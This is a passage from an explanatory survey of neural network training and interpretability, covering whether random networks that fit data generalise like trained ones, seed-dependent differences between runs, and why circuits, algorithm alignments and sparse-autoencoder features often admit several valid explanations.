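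Large weights produce large outputs, so the loss is tiny as soon as the network gets every example right. Under the logistic loss, an example with a score of 10 on the correct side contributes about 0.005% of the gradient it would if it were badly misclassified. Training therefore almost stops while the boundary between the classes is still close to some of the examples. Guessed networks do not have this problem, because rescaling a layer of a ReLU network without biases changes the size of its outputs but not its classifications.

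Peleg and Hein also started gradient descent from guessed networks that already fitted the data perfectly. Further training improved the test accuracy of almost all of them. Widening the networks improved the trained ones but left the guessed ones about the same. Adding layers made guessed networks worse and did not help trained ones. Peleg and Hein attribute the benefit of width to gradient descent and the harm from depth to the architecture, at least for such small training sets.

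Guessing becomes impractical as the training set grows. Labels chosen by tossing a coin match 16 examples on average once in 65,536 attempts, and 32 examples once in about 4.3 billion. The number of guesses needed to find a network that fits the training set rises in much the same way.

### Counting the networks that fit

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, studied larger training sets by estimating how many networks fit the data instead of guessing weights at random until some fit. They allowed each weight only two values, −1 and 1, so a network with N weights has 2^N possible settings. Their networks had between 75,958 and 151,862 weights.

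They used the Wang-Landau algorithm, which physicists developed to count the states of a system at each energy. Here it estimates how many networks have each combination of training and test accuracy. At each step it proposes flipping a few weights, and it tends to reject moves to combinations it estimates are more common than the current one. If it estimates that 1,000 times as many networks have a test accuracy of 70% as of 75%, it accepts a proposed move from 75% to 70% only once in 1,000 times. After each step it raises its estimate for the current network's combination. When it visits all combinations about equally often, the estimates are close to the true proportions. The longest count took 645 hours.

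The table compares the average test accuracy after gradient descent with the most common test accuracy among all networks that fit the training data. It covers the smallest of the three architectures.

| Training pictures | MNIST, random | MNIST, trained | Fashion-MNIST, random | Fashion-MNIST, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
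| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient descent generally shrinks as the training set grows. This could reconcile two earlier results. Peleg and Hein found a large advantage with at most 32 training examples, while Yang and colleagues, using much larger training sets, found that typical networks that fit the training data often did as well as or better than carefully trained ones.

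The evidence that the gap shrinks is weaker when the gap is measured as a ratio of errors. On MNIST, the typical random network makes 1.7 times as many errors as a trained one with 30 training pictures, and 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST the ratio falls from 1.7 to 1.4. For the other two architectures, the ratio also rises on one dataset and falls on the other. So gradient descent still makes a clear difference at 600 pictures, and these figures don't show that the difference would vanish at 60,000. Networks with only two values per weight may also behave differently from ordinary ones. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* describes the hypothesis as an open question for wide and deep networks.

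Even so, random networks that fit the training data label new pictures far better than chance, although most possible labellings of those pictures are bad. *Neural Redshift* (2024) attributes this to the architecture. Networks with random weights tend to compute simple functions, and simple functions that fit the data usually generalise. Chiang's result held with a different loss function, but not with an architecture designed to have no preference for simple functions.

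Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, prove that random fitting networks generalise when a small network can explain the data. Suppose a network of width w and depth d computes the true function to within a small tolerance. Draw a larger network, of width W and depth D, at random from all those that fit n training examples. Leaving out constants and logarithms, its probability of being wrong on a new input is at most about

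wdWD/n

If w = 10, d = 3, W = 1,000 and D = 10, the formula gives 300,000/n. The large network has about 9 million weights, but the number of examples it needs depends partly on the size of the small network. The omitted factors can be large, so the formula is a better guide to how the error scales than to its actual size.

The proof compares volumes of parameter settings. Many settings make a large network compute the same function as the small one. For example, a ReLU unit that stays off for every input adds nothing to the output, so its outgoing weights can take any value. A bad function rarely fits all the training data. One that is wrong on 10% of inputs gets 300 random examples right with a probability of 0.9³⁰⁰, or about 2 in 100 trillion. With enough data, the good settings therefore take up far more volume than the bad ones that still fit.

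The theorem supports the volume hypothesis for tasks that have a small solution. But it guarantees only that random networks are rarely wrong, so two of them could still err on different inputs.

### Training without random batches

Guess and check removes the whole training path. A milder experiment keeps gradient descent but removes the noise from computing each step on a small random batch. Many researchers had credited this noise with leading networks to good solutions.

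In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* (2021), Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues trained an 18-layer image network on CIFAR-10, using all 50,000 pictures at every step. They kept adding changes until the network performed as well as one trained the ordinary way.

| Training method | Steps | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random batches of 128 pictures | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| All pictures at every step, otherwise the same settings | 300 | 75.42% |
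| Longer training with a new learning-rate schedule | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| The same, with a limit on the length of the gradient | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| The same, with a gradient penalty and a higher learning rate | 3,000 | 95.68% |

The penalty comes from a theoretical analysis of what random batches do. To a good approximation, training with them lowers the ordinary loss plus a small multiple of

average over batches of ‖gradient on that batch‖²

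This penalises solutions where the gradients from different parts of the data point in different directions. Suppose half the batches have a gradient of 2 for some weight and the other half have −2. The gradient for the whole dataset is 0, so plain gradient descent would not change the weight. But the average squared gradient is 4, so the penalty pushes training towards a solution where the gradient is small for each batch.

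In these runs the network was still trained on randomly cropped and flipped versions of the pictures. To remove that randomness too, Geiping and colleagues made ten fixed variations of each picture before training. The network then reached 95.11% accuracy, although nothing in training was random once they had chosen the starting weights.

Wilson cites this experiment, along with guess and check, to argue that the optimiser's biases are unnecessary. The experiment does show that the noise is unnecessary, but its last improvement came from a penalty that imitates the noise's effect, so the experiment does not show that networks can do equally well without the bias. Peleg and Hein's correction also weakens the evidence from guess and check.

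Equal accuracy also doesn't mean that the networks learned the same function. At 95.7%, each network gets about 430 of the 10,000 test pictures wrong. Two such networks could disagree on from none of the pictures, if they make identical mistakes, to about 860, if they never get the same picture wrong.

### A million runs compared picture by picture

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared the individual answers of separately trained networks. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units each, about 1.85 million parameters, to tell whether a pictured digit was even or odd. They repeated the training a million times from different random starts, always on the same 10,000 pictures, and stopped each run when the network classified all of them correctly. They then recorded its answers on 100 test pictures and treated each list of 100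 answers as a function. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible lists.

Although an enormous number of functions were possible, a few dozen accounted for 90% of the runs. Mingard and colleagues also estimated how often each function would appear among networks with randomly drawn weights that fitted the training data. The same few dozen functions made up 90% of this distribution, which is the Bayesian posterior. The two estimates of a function's frequency typically differed by less than a factor of ten, and the average error was 1.88% for trained networks and 1.61% for the Bayesian sample.

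Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement with other optimisers, with networks that classify pictures of clothes and with one that classifies film reviews. Changing the optimiser or the batch size shifted the frequencies only slightly. They conclude that the main preference for some functions over others is present before training begins, and that gradient descent adds a smaller effect.

These results are the best evidence that the training path matters little. They also concern much larger training sets than guess and check can handle, which fits the trend that Pakman and colleagues report. But Mingard and colleagues used a formula for infinitely wide networks instead of sampling random networks of the size they trained, and Peleg and Hein object that such an approximation does not apply to practical networks. Mingard's thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (2025),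 describes the match as a property of wide networks and connects its breakdown with feature learning. Much of what good image networks do seems to depend on feature learning, so the match may fail for the networks people care about most.

The formula for lazy training did less well in the same experiment. Only 65.8% of the million runs learned a function that the formula produced, and it missed some fairly common ones. Mingard and colleagues suspect that this is because the formula assumes infinitely small steps.

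The count of a few dozen functions is also low because the test had only 100 pictures. If two runs disagree at random on one picture in a hundred, they give identical answers to 100 pictures 37% of the time, but practically never to 10,000. Mingard and colleagues kept the test small so that functions would recur often enough to count. Their results support the claim that separate runs give nearly the same answers on pictures like those in the training data, but not that they learn exactly the same function.

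### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

All those test pictures came from the same source as the training data. Real networks can differ on other inputs, as the two-arm network and the one that goes flat do below x = −1.

McCoy and colleagues observed this with BERT, a language model from Google. They fine-tuned many copies to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started with the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small added layer. Their accuracy was almost the same on ordinary test sentences but varied widely on sentences designed to expose shortcuts.

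One such test swaps the people in a sentence. "The judge thanked the actor" does not imply "the actor thanked the judge", but a model that checks only whether the two sentences share the same words will answer that it does. This shortcut usually works on the training sentences, so a run that learns it has nearly the same loss as a run that learns to use word order. Small differences in the training path can therefore determine which one a run learns.

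D'Amour and colleagues call this problem underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data similar to the training data but behave differently in other conditions. They found examples in image recognition, medicine and language, including models that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices in a run.

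A developer who tests one run therefore learns little about how another would handle unfamiliar inputs. Comparing several runs on such inputs would reveal some differences, but only for the kinds of input the developer thought to include.

The copies of BERT shared their pretrained weights, so models trained separately from the beginning could differ more. Repeating all of pretraining is expensive, but in 2025 a project called PolyPythias did so for several small language models, using a different seed for each run. Most runs took a similar course, though a few did not. This is reassuring for researchers who study how abilities develop during training. But models that improve at the same rate and reach the same scores may still complete a particular sentence differently, and these models were far smaller than the ones most people use.

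Image generators provide some of the best evidence that separately trained networks can produce closely matching outputs. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it step by step to produce a picture. Researchers have found that diffusion models with different architectures, trained on the same data, produce nearly identical pictures when they start from the same noise. This is a more demanding test than comparing classifiers, because the models have to agree on thousands of pixels instead of a single label.

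The task probably explains part of this agreement. A diffusion model is trained to estimate an original picture from a noisy copy. Under a squared loss, each noisy input has a single best estimate, the average of all the originals that could have produced it, weighted by their probability. The added noise also spreads the training inputs widely, so fewer inputs are as far from the data as x = −3 is in the three-point example.

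But a shared task can't be the whole explanation. A model that always produced the best output for a finite training set would end up reproducing the training pictures, so models that generate new pictures don't produce exactly those outputs. If these models still agree with one another, they must also share a bias that makes them depart from the best outputs in similar ways.

### Two ways to add

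Networks that agree on every input can still differ in mechanism. Addition modulo 113 is a good test because researchers can check all 12,769 pairs of numbers. In 2023, Zhong and colleagues found that networks trained on modular addition can learn either of two algorithms, which they named the Clock and the Pizza. The Clock is the rotation method that Nanda and colleagues had already found.

Both algorithms place each number on a circle. The Clock adds the two angles by multiplying their cosines and sines. The Pizza instead finds the point halfway between the two numbers:

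½(cos A + cos B, sin A + sin B) = cos((A − B)/2) · (cos((A + B)/2), sin((A + B)/2))

The angle of this point is half the sum of the two numbers' angles, so the network has to double it. At frequency 14, the numbers 100 and 20 are at 44/113 and 54/113 of a turn. The halfway point's angle is 49/113 of a turn, and doubling it gives 98/113, the position of the correct answer, 7.

The factor cos((A − B)/2) is the distance of the halfway point from the centre of the circle. It is 0.96 for 100 and 20, but only 0.014 for 24 and 20, which are almost opposite each other at this frequency. The signal for the second pair is so weak that the Pizza has to use other frequencies, whereas the Clock works equally well for every pair. Researchers can therefore tell the two apart, even when all the answers are right, by comparing how far a network's score for the right answer exceeds its other scores on different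 pairs.

According to Zhong and colleagues, small changes to the settings or the starting weights can determine which of two algorithms a network learns, and some networks use both at once. So networks that learn the same function can compute it by different mechanisms, depending on the training path.

How different the Clock and the Pizza are depends on how much detail we include. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* argues that networks trained on this task all carry out the same, more abstract algorithm. Both mechanisms do use circles and combine several frequencies. From that description we could predict that a new network will use circles, but not that it will have trouble with the inputs 24 and 20 at frequency 14.

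### Do representations converge?

Nobody has worked out the complete algorithm a large model uses, so researchers compare models' internal representations. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that the representations of different models become more alike as the models improve, even when one model learns from pictures and another from text. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, because the models would be converging on a common representation of reality.

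Researchers compare models by checking which items each one represents as similar. In 2026 Gröger and colleagues found that the result depends on how similarity is measured. For example, suppose one model places a cat, a dog and a lorry at positions 0, 1 and 3 on a line, and another places them at 0, 1 and 30. In both models, the cat and dog are each other's nearest neighbours, and the lorry's nearest neighbour is the dog. A measure that counts shared nearest neighbours would rate the two models as identical, but one that compares distances would not.

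A theoretical result by Braun and colleagues on linear networks with the smallest possible weights suggests that training methods that favour small weights might make representations from separate runs more alike. Even then, two networks could represent the same items as similar but use that information differently in later layers.

Barez and colleagues list convergence among the core hypotheses of mechanistic interpretability. But they also list a known problem with sparse autoencoders, which are used to find features. The features they find change with the random seed. If two autoencoders trained on the same network find different features, then differences between the features found in two networks may also come from the method.

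Kumar and colleagues (2025) showed that networks with matching outputs can have very different internals. They studied small networks that each draw a single picture by taking a pixel's position as input and giving its colour as output. Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they found interesting. Kumar and colleagues used gradient descent to train other networks to draw the same pictures.

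In the bred networks, changing one weight could alter a recognisable part of the picture, such as the mouth of a skull. Similar changes in the trained networks tended to distort the picture without following its parts. Kumar and colleagues describe the internals of the trained networks as fractured, meaning that they split up things that belong together, and entangled, meaning that they mix things that should be separate.

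This comparison is between two different search methods, and Picbreeder's visitors weren't aiming for a particular picture, so it is weak evidence about how much two runs of gradient descent would differ. Large models trained on varied data may also be better organised internally than a small network trained to produce one picture. But the Picbreeder and gradient-descent networks gave practically the same output at every pixel, so no test of that output could have shown which had a separate control for the skull's mouth.

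## Does a trained network have one correct explanation?

Researchers studying the same trained network, with its weights fixed, may explain how it works in different ways, all of which pass accepted tests. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and assumptions allow only one value for it. Similarly, the explanation of a network is identifiable if only one candidate meets the researchers' criteria. If many do, passing the tests is weak evidence that any one of them is correct.

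### Two ways to look for a mechanism

In 2025 Méloux and colleagues distinguished two strategies for explaining a trained network. In where-then-what, researchers look for a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces its behaviour, and then interpret the circuit. OpenAI's work on closing quotations followed this order. In what-then-where, researchers propose an algorithm and then search the network's activity for the algorithm's variables.

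A network for XOR with two hidden units can illustrate both. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1, and its output is

ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

We read any output above 0.5 as 1 and any other as 0. The first unit counts the ones among the inputs, so its activity is 0, 1 or 2. The second unit's activity is 1 only if both inputs are 1. We call this the counting network.

Where-then-what needs a measure of how well a circuit C stands in for the whole network f. The circuit error is the share of inputs on which the two disagree:

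E(C) = (number of inputs x with f_C(x) ≠ f(x)) / (number of inputs)

Here f_C is the function that remains when only the circuit is active. If we delete the second unit by setting its activity to zero, the counting network gets three of the four inputs right but answers 1 for (1, 1), so the circuit error is 0.25. A perfect circuit has an error of 0.

Interpreting a perfect circuit involves further choices. If we treat any activity above zero in the counting network as "true", the first unit is an OR gate, the second is an AND gate, and the network computes "OR and not AND". But the weights don't determine whether high activity means "true", so we could reverse the convention for either unit. Two units therefore have four descriptions that differ only in their labels, and six units have 2⁶ = 64.

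What-then-where relies on swaps. Researchers run the network on one input, the source, and record part of its hidden activity. They then run it on another input, the base, and put the recorded activity in place of the base's own. The algorithm gets the same treatment, with one of its variables taking the value it had for the source. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which network and algorithm give the same answer:

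IIA = share of pairs (b, s) for which f(b; h ← h(s)) = A(b; v ← v(s))

where b is the base, s the source, h the part of the network's activity, A the algorithm and v its variable. Lindsey and colleagues made a swap much like this with Texas and California features.

"OR and not AND" passes this test. If the base is (1, 0) and the source is (1, 1), replacing the second unit's activity with its value from the source changes the output to 1 − 2 = −1, which we read as 0. The same swap in the algorithm changes AND from 0 to 1, and the answer also becomes 0. Every other swap of either unit also gives a match, so the IIA is 1.

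A second algorithm is "count the ones and answer 1 if the count is odd". The first unit seems to hold the count, since its activity always equals it. But swapping that unit alone gives the right answer for only 11 of the 16 pairs, an IIA of 0.69, because the second unit still reflects the base. Swapping both units together raises the IIA to 1. A third algorithm, "compare the inputs and pass on whether they differ", also has an IIA of 1 for the same swap. So three algorithms align perfectly with a network of two hidden units.

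The test does rule out the algorithm "check whether only the first input is 1, check whether only the second is, and answer 1 if either is true". The counting network has identical hidden activity for (1, 0) and (0, 1), so no part of that activity can stand for "only the first input is 1".

Méloux and colleagues tested both strategies on networks small enough to list the candidate explanations. One network that had learned XOR had two hidden layers of three units each. It has 2 × 3 + 3 × 3 + 3 × 1 = 18 connections, so a computer can easily go through all 2¹⁸ = 262,144 ways to keep some and delete the rest.

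They found more than one valid explanation at every stage. Several circuits reproduced the behaviour perfectly, and a single circuit had several valid interpretations. Several algorithms aligned perfectly with the network, and a single algorithm could align equally well with different parts of its activity. They still found multiple explanations in larger networks and under other training conditions.

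### Sixteen perfect circuits

A network can have many perfect circuits if it contains redundant parts. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives an example with six components whose values the network combines by XOR (⊕). The XOR of several values is 1 if an odd number of them are 1.

- v₁ = x₂
- v₂ = v₃ = x₁
- v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂
- v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂, which is always 0

The two copies of x₁ cancel, and so do the two copies of x₁ ⊕ x₂, so the network outputs x₂. The six components have 64 subsets, and 16 of them give the right output for every input. One is v₁ alone, and another is v₂ and v₄, since x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂.

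Researchers usually prefer small circuits, but "small" can mean several things. Hadad and colleagues define four grades of minimality, each stricter than the one before.

| Requirement for a perfect circuit | Circuits that meet it |
|---|---|
| None beyond perfect agreement | 16 |
| Quasi-minimal: removing some component breaks it | 16 |
| Locally minimal: removing any single component breaks it | 8 |
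| Subset-minimal: removing any group of components breaks it | 5 |
| Cardinally minimal: no perfect circuit has fewer components | 1 |

The circuit v₁, v₂, v₃ shows why local minimality is a weak condition. Removing any one component breaks the circuit, but removing both v₂ and v₃ leaves v₁, which works on its own.

Only the strictest grade leaves a single circuit, and it does not always do so. With three copies of v₁, the network would still output x₂, but three circuits would tie for the smallest.

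The smallest circuit is also not the whole mechanism. The network computes all six components every time. Disabling v₂ changes the output to x₁ ⊕ x₂, which would surprise anyone who thought v₁ alone produced the output. Someone who had chosen v₂ and v₄ as the explanation would predict that change correctly, but would wrongly expect disabling v₁ to have no effect, when it makes the output 0 for every input. Each circuit is a good guide only to the effects of disabling its own components. A complete account would include all six and explain how they cancel.

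### Aligning an algorithm with an untrained network

In the counting network, we looked for each variable in one unit or in the whole hidden layer. In larger networks, a variable may be spread over many neurons. Researchers therefore apply a reversible function, the alignment map, to a layer's activity, swap part of the result, and apply the inverse to recover ordinary activity. They usually train the map to maximize the IIA and usually restrict it to linear functions, such as rotations.

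Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without this restriction. They proved that any algorithm for a task then aligns perfectly with any network that performs it, under a few conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Different inputs produce different activity in every layer.
- In every layer, some pattern of activity leads to each possible output.
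- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

The proof works because each layer still contains complete information about the input. An unrestricted map can use that information to look up the values the algorithm's variables would have. After a swap, it can produce a pattern of activity that makes the network give the algorithm's answer. The map then performs the computation that the test is meant to detect in the network. Similarly, we can decode a string of random letters into any message of the same length if we choose the key afterwards.

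The theorem doesn't apply to the counting network because the network gives (1, 0) and (0, 1) the same activity. Sutter and colleagues argue that language models probably don't lose information in this way, and prove that transformers with random weights almost surely don't, if we ignore rounding.

Proving that a map exists does not show that anyone could find it, so the researchers also trained some maps. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. The proposed algorithm first determines whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA, then picks the right name. The networks were Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and only those with at least 160 million had learned the task.

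With a flexible enough map, the algorithm aligned perfectly with untrained models of every size, whose weights were still random. The largest model began to learn the task around step 3,000, but an eight-layer nonlinear map gave near-perfect alignment at every stage of training. The untrained models could not do the task, so they can't have been using the algorithm to do it.

Two of the experiments suggest ways to reject such alignments. When Sutter and colleagues tested a map on names outside its training data, the IIA was low. The map had apparently learned facts about particular names, much as a network memorises random labels. With linear maps, the IIA roughly followed the model's performance during training and came close to perfect only in the fully trained model.

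Neither test is decisive. A linear map's IIA sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy on the task, so even a linear map may partly learn the task itself. Researchers also have evidence that networks encode some features nonlinearly, and a linear map could miss those. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex a map to allow, which is the dilemma their title refers to.

The objection is weaker against the account of the addition network, which Nanda and colleagues tested by deleting fixed directions from the neurons' activity. They did not use a trained map, so the algorithm could not have come from one.

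### Features that depend on the seed

Sparse autoencoders, which break a layer's activity down into features, also give more than one explanation of the same layer. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same layer of the same language model, using identical data in the same order. The autoencoders in each pair differed only in their random starting weights.

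Paulo and Belrose compared two autoencoders by pairing each feature in one with a feature in the other so that the average similarity was as high as possible. They counted a feature as shared if its directions for reading and writing activity both had the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two autoencoders with about 32,000 features each, trained on a small Pythia model, shared 42% of their features. Autoencoders with 131,000 features, trained on the larger Llama 3 8B, shared only 30%.

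Training more autoencoders reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine autoencoders for the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these unmatched features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, while its closest match in the other autoencoder responded to something unrelated. A researcher who trained only one autoencoder might therefore miss some interpretable features.

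In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2 to look more closely at what changes between runs. They called a feature stable if a similar one appeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if one appeared in at most 5%. The results depended on how the autoencoder limits the number of active features.

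| Type of autoencoder | Active features at a time | Variation in activity explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on every active feature | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| Only the 64 largest kept (TopK) | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| Learned threshold for each feature (JumpReLU) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The most repeatable type was also the least accurate. More training at first reduced the share of unstable features in the TopK autoencoders, but that share levelled off at about 8%.

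Unstable features had less effect on GPT-2. They were active less often, so Gerasimov and colleagues removed four of them for every stable one to make the comparison fair. Removing the stable features still did much more damage to both the reconstruction of the layer's activity and the model's predictions. Unstable features also tended to respond to superficial patterns. The word "substring" appeared in the automatic descriptions of 38.9% of them, compared with 11.3% of stable ones.

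The unstable features of different runs covered largely the same subspaces, even though their individual directions did not recur. This can happen in the earlier example, where the features for wheels, fur and writing point in directions 120° apart in a plane. Suppose a second autoencoder finds three features in the same plane, each turned by 60°. The cosine similarity between any old feature and its nearest new one is then only 0.5, so none of them match. But either set can describe every point in the plane by adding up positive amounts of its features.

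Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with artificial data. They generated activity in 32 dimensions from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but the 20 in the plane had only about a 25% chance of reappearing. This shows that shared subspaces are enough to produce unstable features, though Gerasimov and colleagues point out that not every unstable feature in a real model necessarily arises this way.

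They also trained autoencoders on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Automatic descriptions of the features could still score well, but most of the stable features disappeared. Checking whether a feature recurs can therefore expose a problem even when the feature's description is plausible.

### The cost of finding the best circuit

Researchers could narrow down the many circuits by accepting only the smallest, but this is of little use if they can't find it. A network with 300 components has 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, possible subsets of components, so trying them all is impossible.

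Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied whether cleverer methods could avoid such a search in plain layered networks, which also form part of every transformer. They showed that finding the smallest circuit that reproduces a network's output for a single input is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe, no method can solve every case in a time that grows no faster than a power of the network's size.

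Finding the smallest circuit that works for all inputs is harder still, because even checking one candidate may require searching through the inputs. Many of these problems remain hard for networks with few layers, and many have no efficient method guaranteed to come close to the best answer.

Quasi-minimal circuits are much easier to find. Suppose an algorithm adds components one at a time from a list in any order. The circuit fails with no components and works with all of them, so at some point adding a component must turn a failing circuit into a working one. Repeatedly halving the list finds such a component, and takes only about 20 tests for a million components.

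The search is fast, but the circuit it finds depends on an arbitrary ordering of the components. In the network with six components, if the order is v₂, v₄, v₃, v₅, v₁, v₆, keeping the first three or four fails and keeping the first five works. The search therefore stops at a circuit of five components, although v₁ alone would be enough. If the order is v₁ to v₆, keeping the first three works and so does keeping only the first, so the search finds v₁ alone.

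Stricter tests of agreement are also expensive. Researchers usually compare a circuit with its network on a sample of inputs. Hadad and colleagues instead used verification software to prove that the two stay close throughout a continuous region:

‖f_C(z) − f(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z within a distance ε of a chosen input

In experiments on image networks, even tiny changes to the input could make circuits found by sampling disagree with the network. Requiring guaranteed agreement removes circuits that agree with the network only by luck, but it would keep all 16 perfect circuits above, since they agree with their network on every possible input.

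The hardness results concern the worst case. Theorists typically prove that a problem is NP-hard by showing how to build an instance of it that encodes another hard problem. Training may never produce networks like that, and programs routinely solve large practical cases of other NP-hard problems, such as scheduling. People were able to find a compact mechanism in the addition network. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes the search easier, but they think the evidence so far points the other way. Their theorems rule out a general method that is guaranteed to find the smallest circuit quickly in every network, but they leave open whether the search is easier in trained networks.

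### Living with several explanations

How much the extra explanations matter depends on what they disagree about. In the counting network, "OR and not AND" correctly describes what each unit contributes, and "an odd number of ones" correctly describes what the hidden layer does as a whole. Pluralists about explanation see no conflict, just as a chemist and a cook can both correctly explain why bread rises. Pluralism resolves cases where several algorithms align with a network at different levels of detail, or where gates merely have different labels.

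It also answers part of the problem with autoencoders. Two sets of features that cover the same plane are like two grids on one map, which give a location different coordinates without either being wrong. But it would be a mistake to treat one of these features as a basic unit of the model's computation, since another run would have divided the plane differently.

Different purposes can also justify different accounts. Someone who wants to make the six-component network output 0 for every input needs to know only that deleting v₁ will do it, while someone who wants to predict the effect of damaging any component needs to know about all six. The circuits conflict only if their supporters claim that each is the whole mechanism.

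Pluralism does not help with the untrained Pythia models, because an algorithm that aligns perfectly with a model that cannot do the task does not describe that model at any level of detail. Researchers need stricter criteria here. A reasonable minimum would be that the map works on new names and that the same procedure fails on a network with random weights. Without such controls, a high IIA from a flexible map shows very little about the network.

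Stricter criteria help less when a network has redundant circuits. Insisting on the smallest circuit would usually reduce the number of candidates, but it would do so by leaving out components that the network uses. It could also require an enormous amount of computation. For such networks, a longer explanation that covers every route to the answer seems better than a unique short one.

Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic position on which an explanation need not be unique, as long as it predicts what the network will do or allows people to change it. They add that anyone who thinks understanding requires a single explanation will need stricter criteria, and they mention the option of checking each explanation against several complementary criteria. Barez and colleagues still list "Interpretation vs. Truth" among the field's open problems.

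Pragmatism suits autoencoders well. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating their features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of a model's activity rather than a list of the features it truly uses. If a feature helps detect fraud or change a model's tone, it doesn't matter that another run would have missed it. Pragmatists can also dismiss Sutter's flexible maps without settling any question about truth, because maps that fail on new names make bad predictions. And they have little reason to worry that the smallest circuit is hard to find when a larger one predicts just as well.

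Some uses require a complete list of a model's features. Paulo and Belrose mention the hope that researchers could use such a list to check that the model will never lie. The list would not have to be unique, since two complete lists could divide up the same activity in different ways. But when 35% of an autoencoder's features appear in none of eight others, some of those features may be new ways of dividing up activity the eight already cover, while others may be things the eight left out.

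## What would count as evidence of understanding

Researchers need a way to tell good explanations of a network from bad ones. The tests they have proposed range from forecasting a test score to proving a theorem about one network's weights.

### Predicting what a network will do

The least demanding test is to predict how well a network will do overall. Scaling laws predict the loss of language models, and generalisation bounds predict performance more loosely. Someone who can make such predictions knows how training usually turns out, but not which function a particular network has learned.

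Predicting particular outputs is harder, but only when the inputs are unfamiliar. On inputs like the training data, anyone can predict what a good network will do by working out the right answer. In the video game with the coin, the explanations "it goes for the coin" and "it runs to the right" lead to the same predictions until someone moves the coin.

The prediction also has to come from something simpler than the network. A copy of the network predicts all its outputs, but nobody understands the network any better for consulting the copy. Barez and colleagues therefore propose measuring how much an explanation helps people to predict outputs they have not seen:

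explanation utility = share of correct predictions with the explanation − share without it

If people predict a model's answers correctly 60% of the time unaided and 75% of the time with the explanation, its utility is 0.15.

Explanations of small networks can pass this test. Someone who knows that a network adds by the Pizza method can predict which pairs of numbers will give it weak signals, and knowing how to add would not be enough to do that. For large language models, the successful explanations are mostly of individual parts. Another model could use short descriptions of single neurons in a Qwen model to predict when they would fire, but predicting what the whole model will write in an untried situation is much harder.

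Even perfect predictions leave the mechanism open, since they are compatible with believing that the bent-line network draws two arms.

### Changing behaviour on purpose

Changing the network exposes that mistake. If the bent-line network drew each arm with a separate unit, deleting the unit for the right arm would leave an output of 0 for every positive input. Deleting the first unit, 2·ReLU(x), instead leaves −x, so the output for 3 becomes −3.

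In a test of this kind, researchers say beforehand which part of a network produces a behaviour, then change that part and compare the result with their prediction. Barez and colleagues give two scores for the outcome:

necessity = 1 − (performance with the part disabled) / (normal performance)

sufficiency = (performance with only that part working) / (normal performance)

Suppose a model gets 80% on a task, 20% when researchers disable a circuit, and 60% when they disable everything else. The circuit's necessity score is 0.75, because disabling it removes three quarters of the model's accuracy. Its sufficiency score is also 0.75, because the circuit alone keeps three quarters of that accuracy. Deleting half the model can easily produce a high necessity score too, so Barez and colleagues also recommend checking the effect on other behaviours and comparing the circuit with random parts of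 the same size. They report that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour, and that it is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once. Parts outside the circuit may handle unusual cases.

Replacing Texas features with California features is a good example of a large model passing such a test. The replacement showed that those features affect which capital the model names, but it didn't show how later layers get from a state to its capital.

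A false explanation can also pass intervention tests. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) repeated a set of published interventions on a small network that they knew the published explanation could not fit. The results were still in the same direction as in the original study.

### Building a network by hand

Lillicrap and Kording would expect people who understood a trained network to be able to write a similar one instead of training it. They wrote in 2019 that the usual ways of studying trained networks did not give practitioners enough understanding even to improve the networks' performance.

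The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has tried building by hand on a very small scale. In January 2026 it published *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, as a challenge to anyone who hopes to explain networks completely. ARC has spent longest studying networks that read a sequence of numbers, one at a time, and have to give the position of the second largest.

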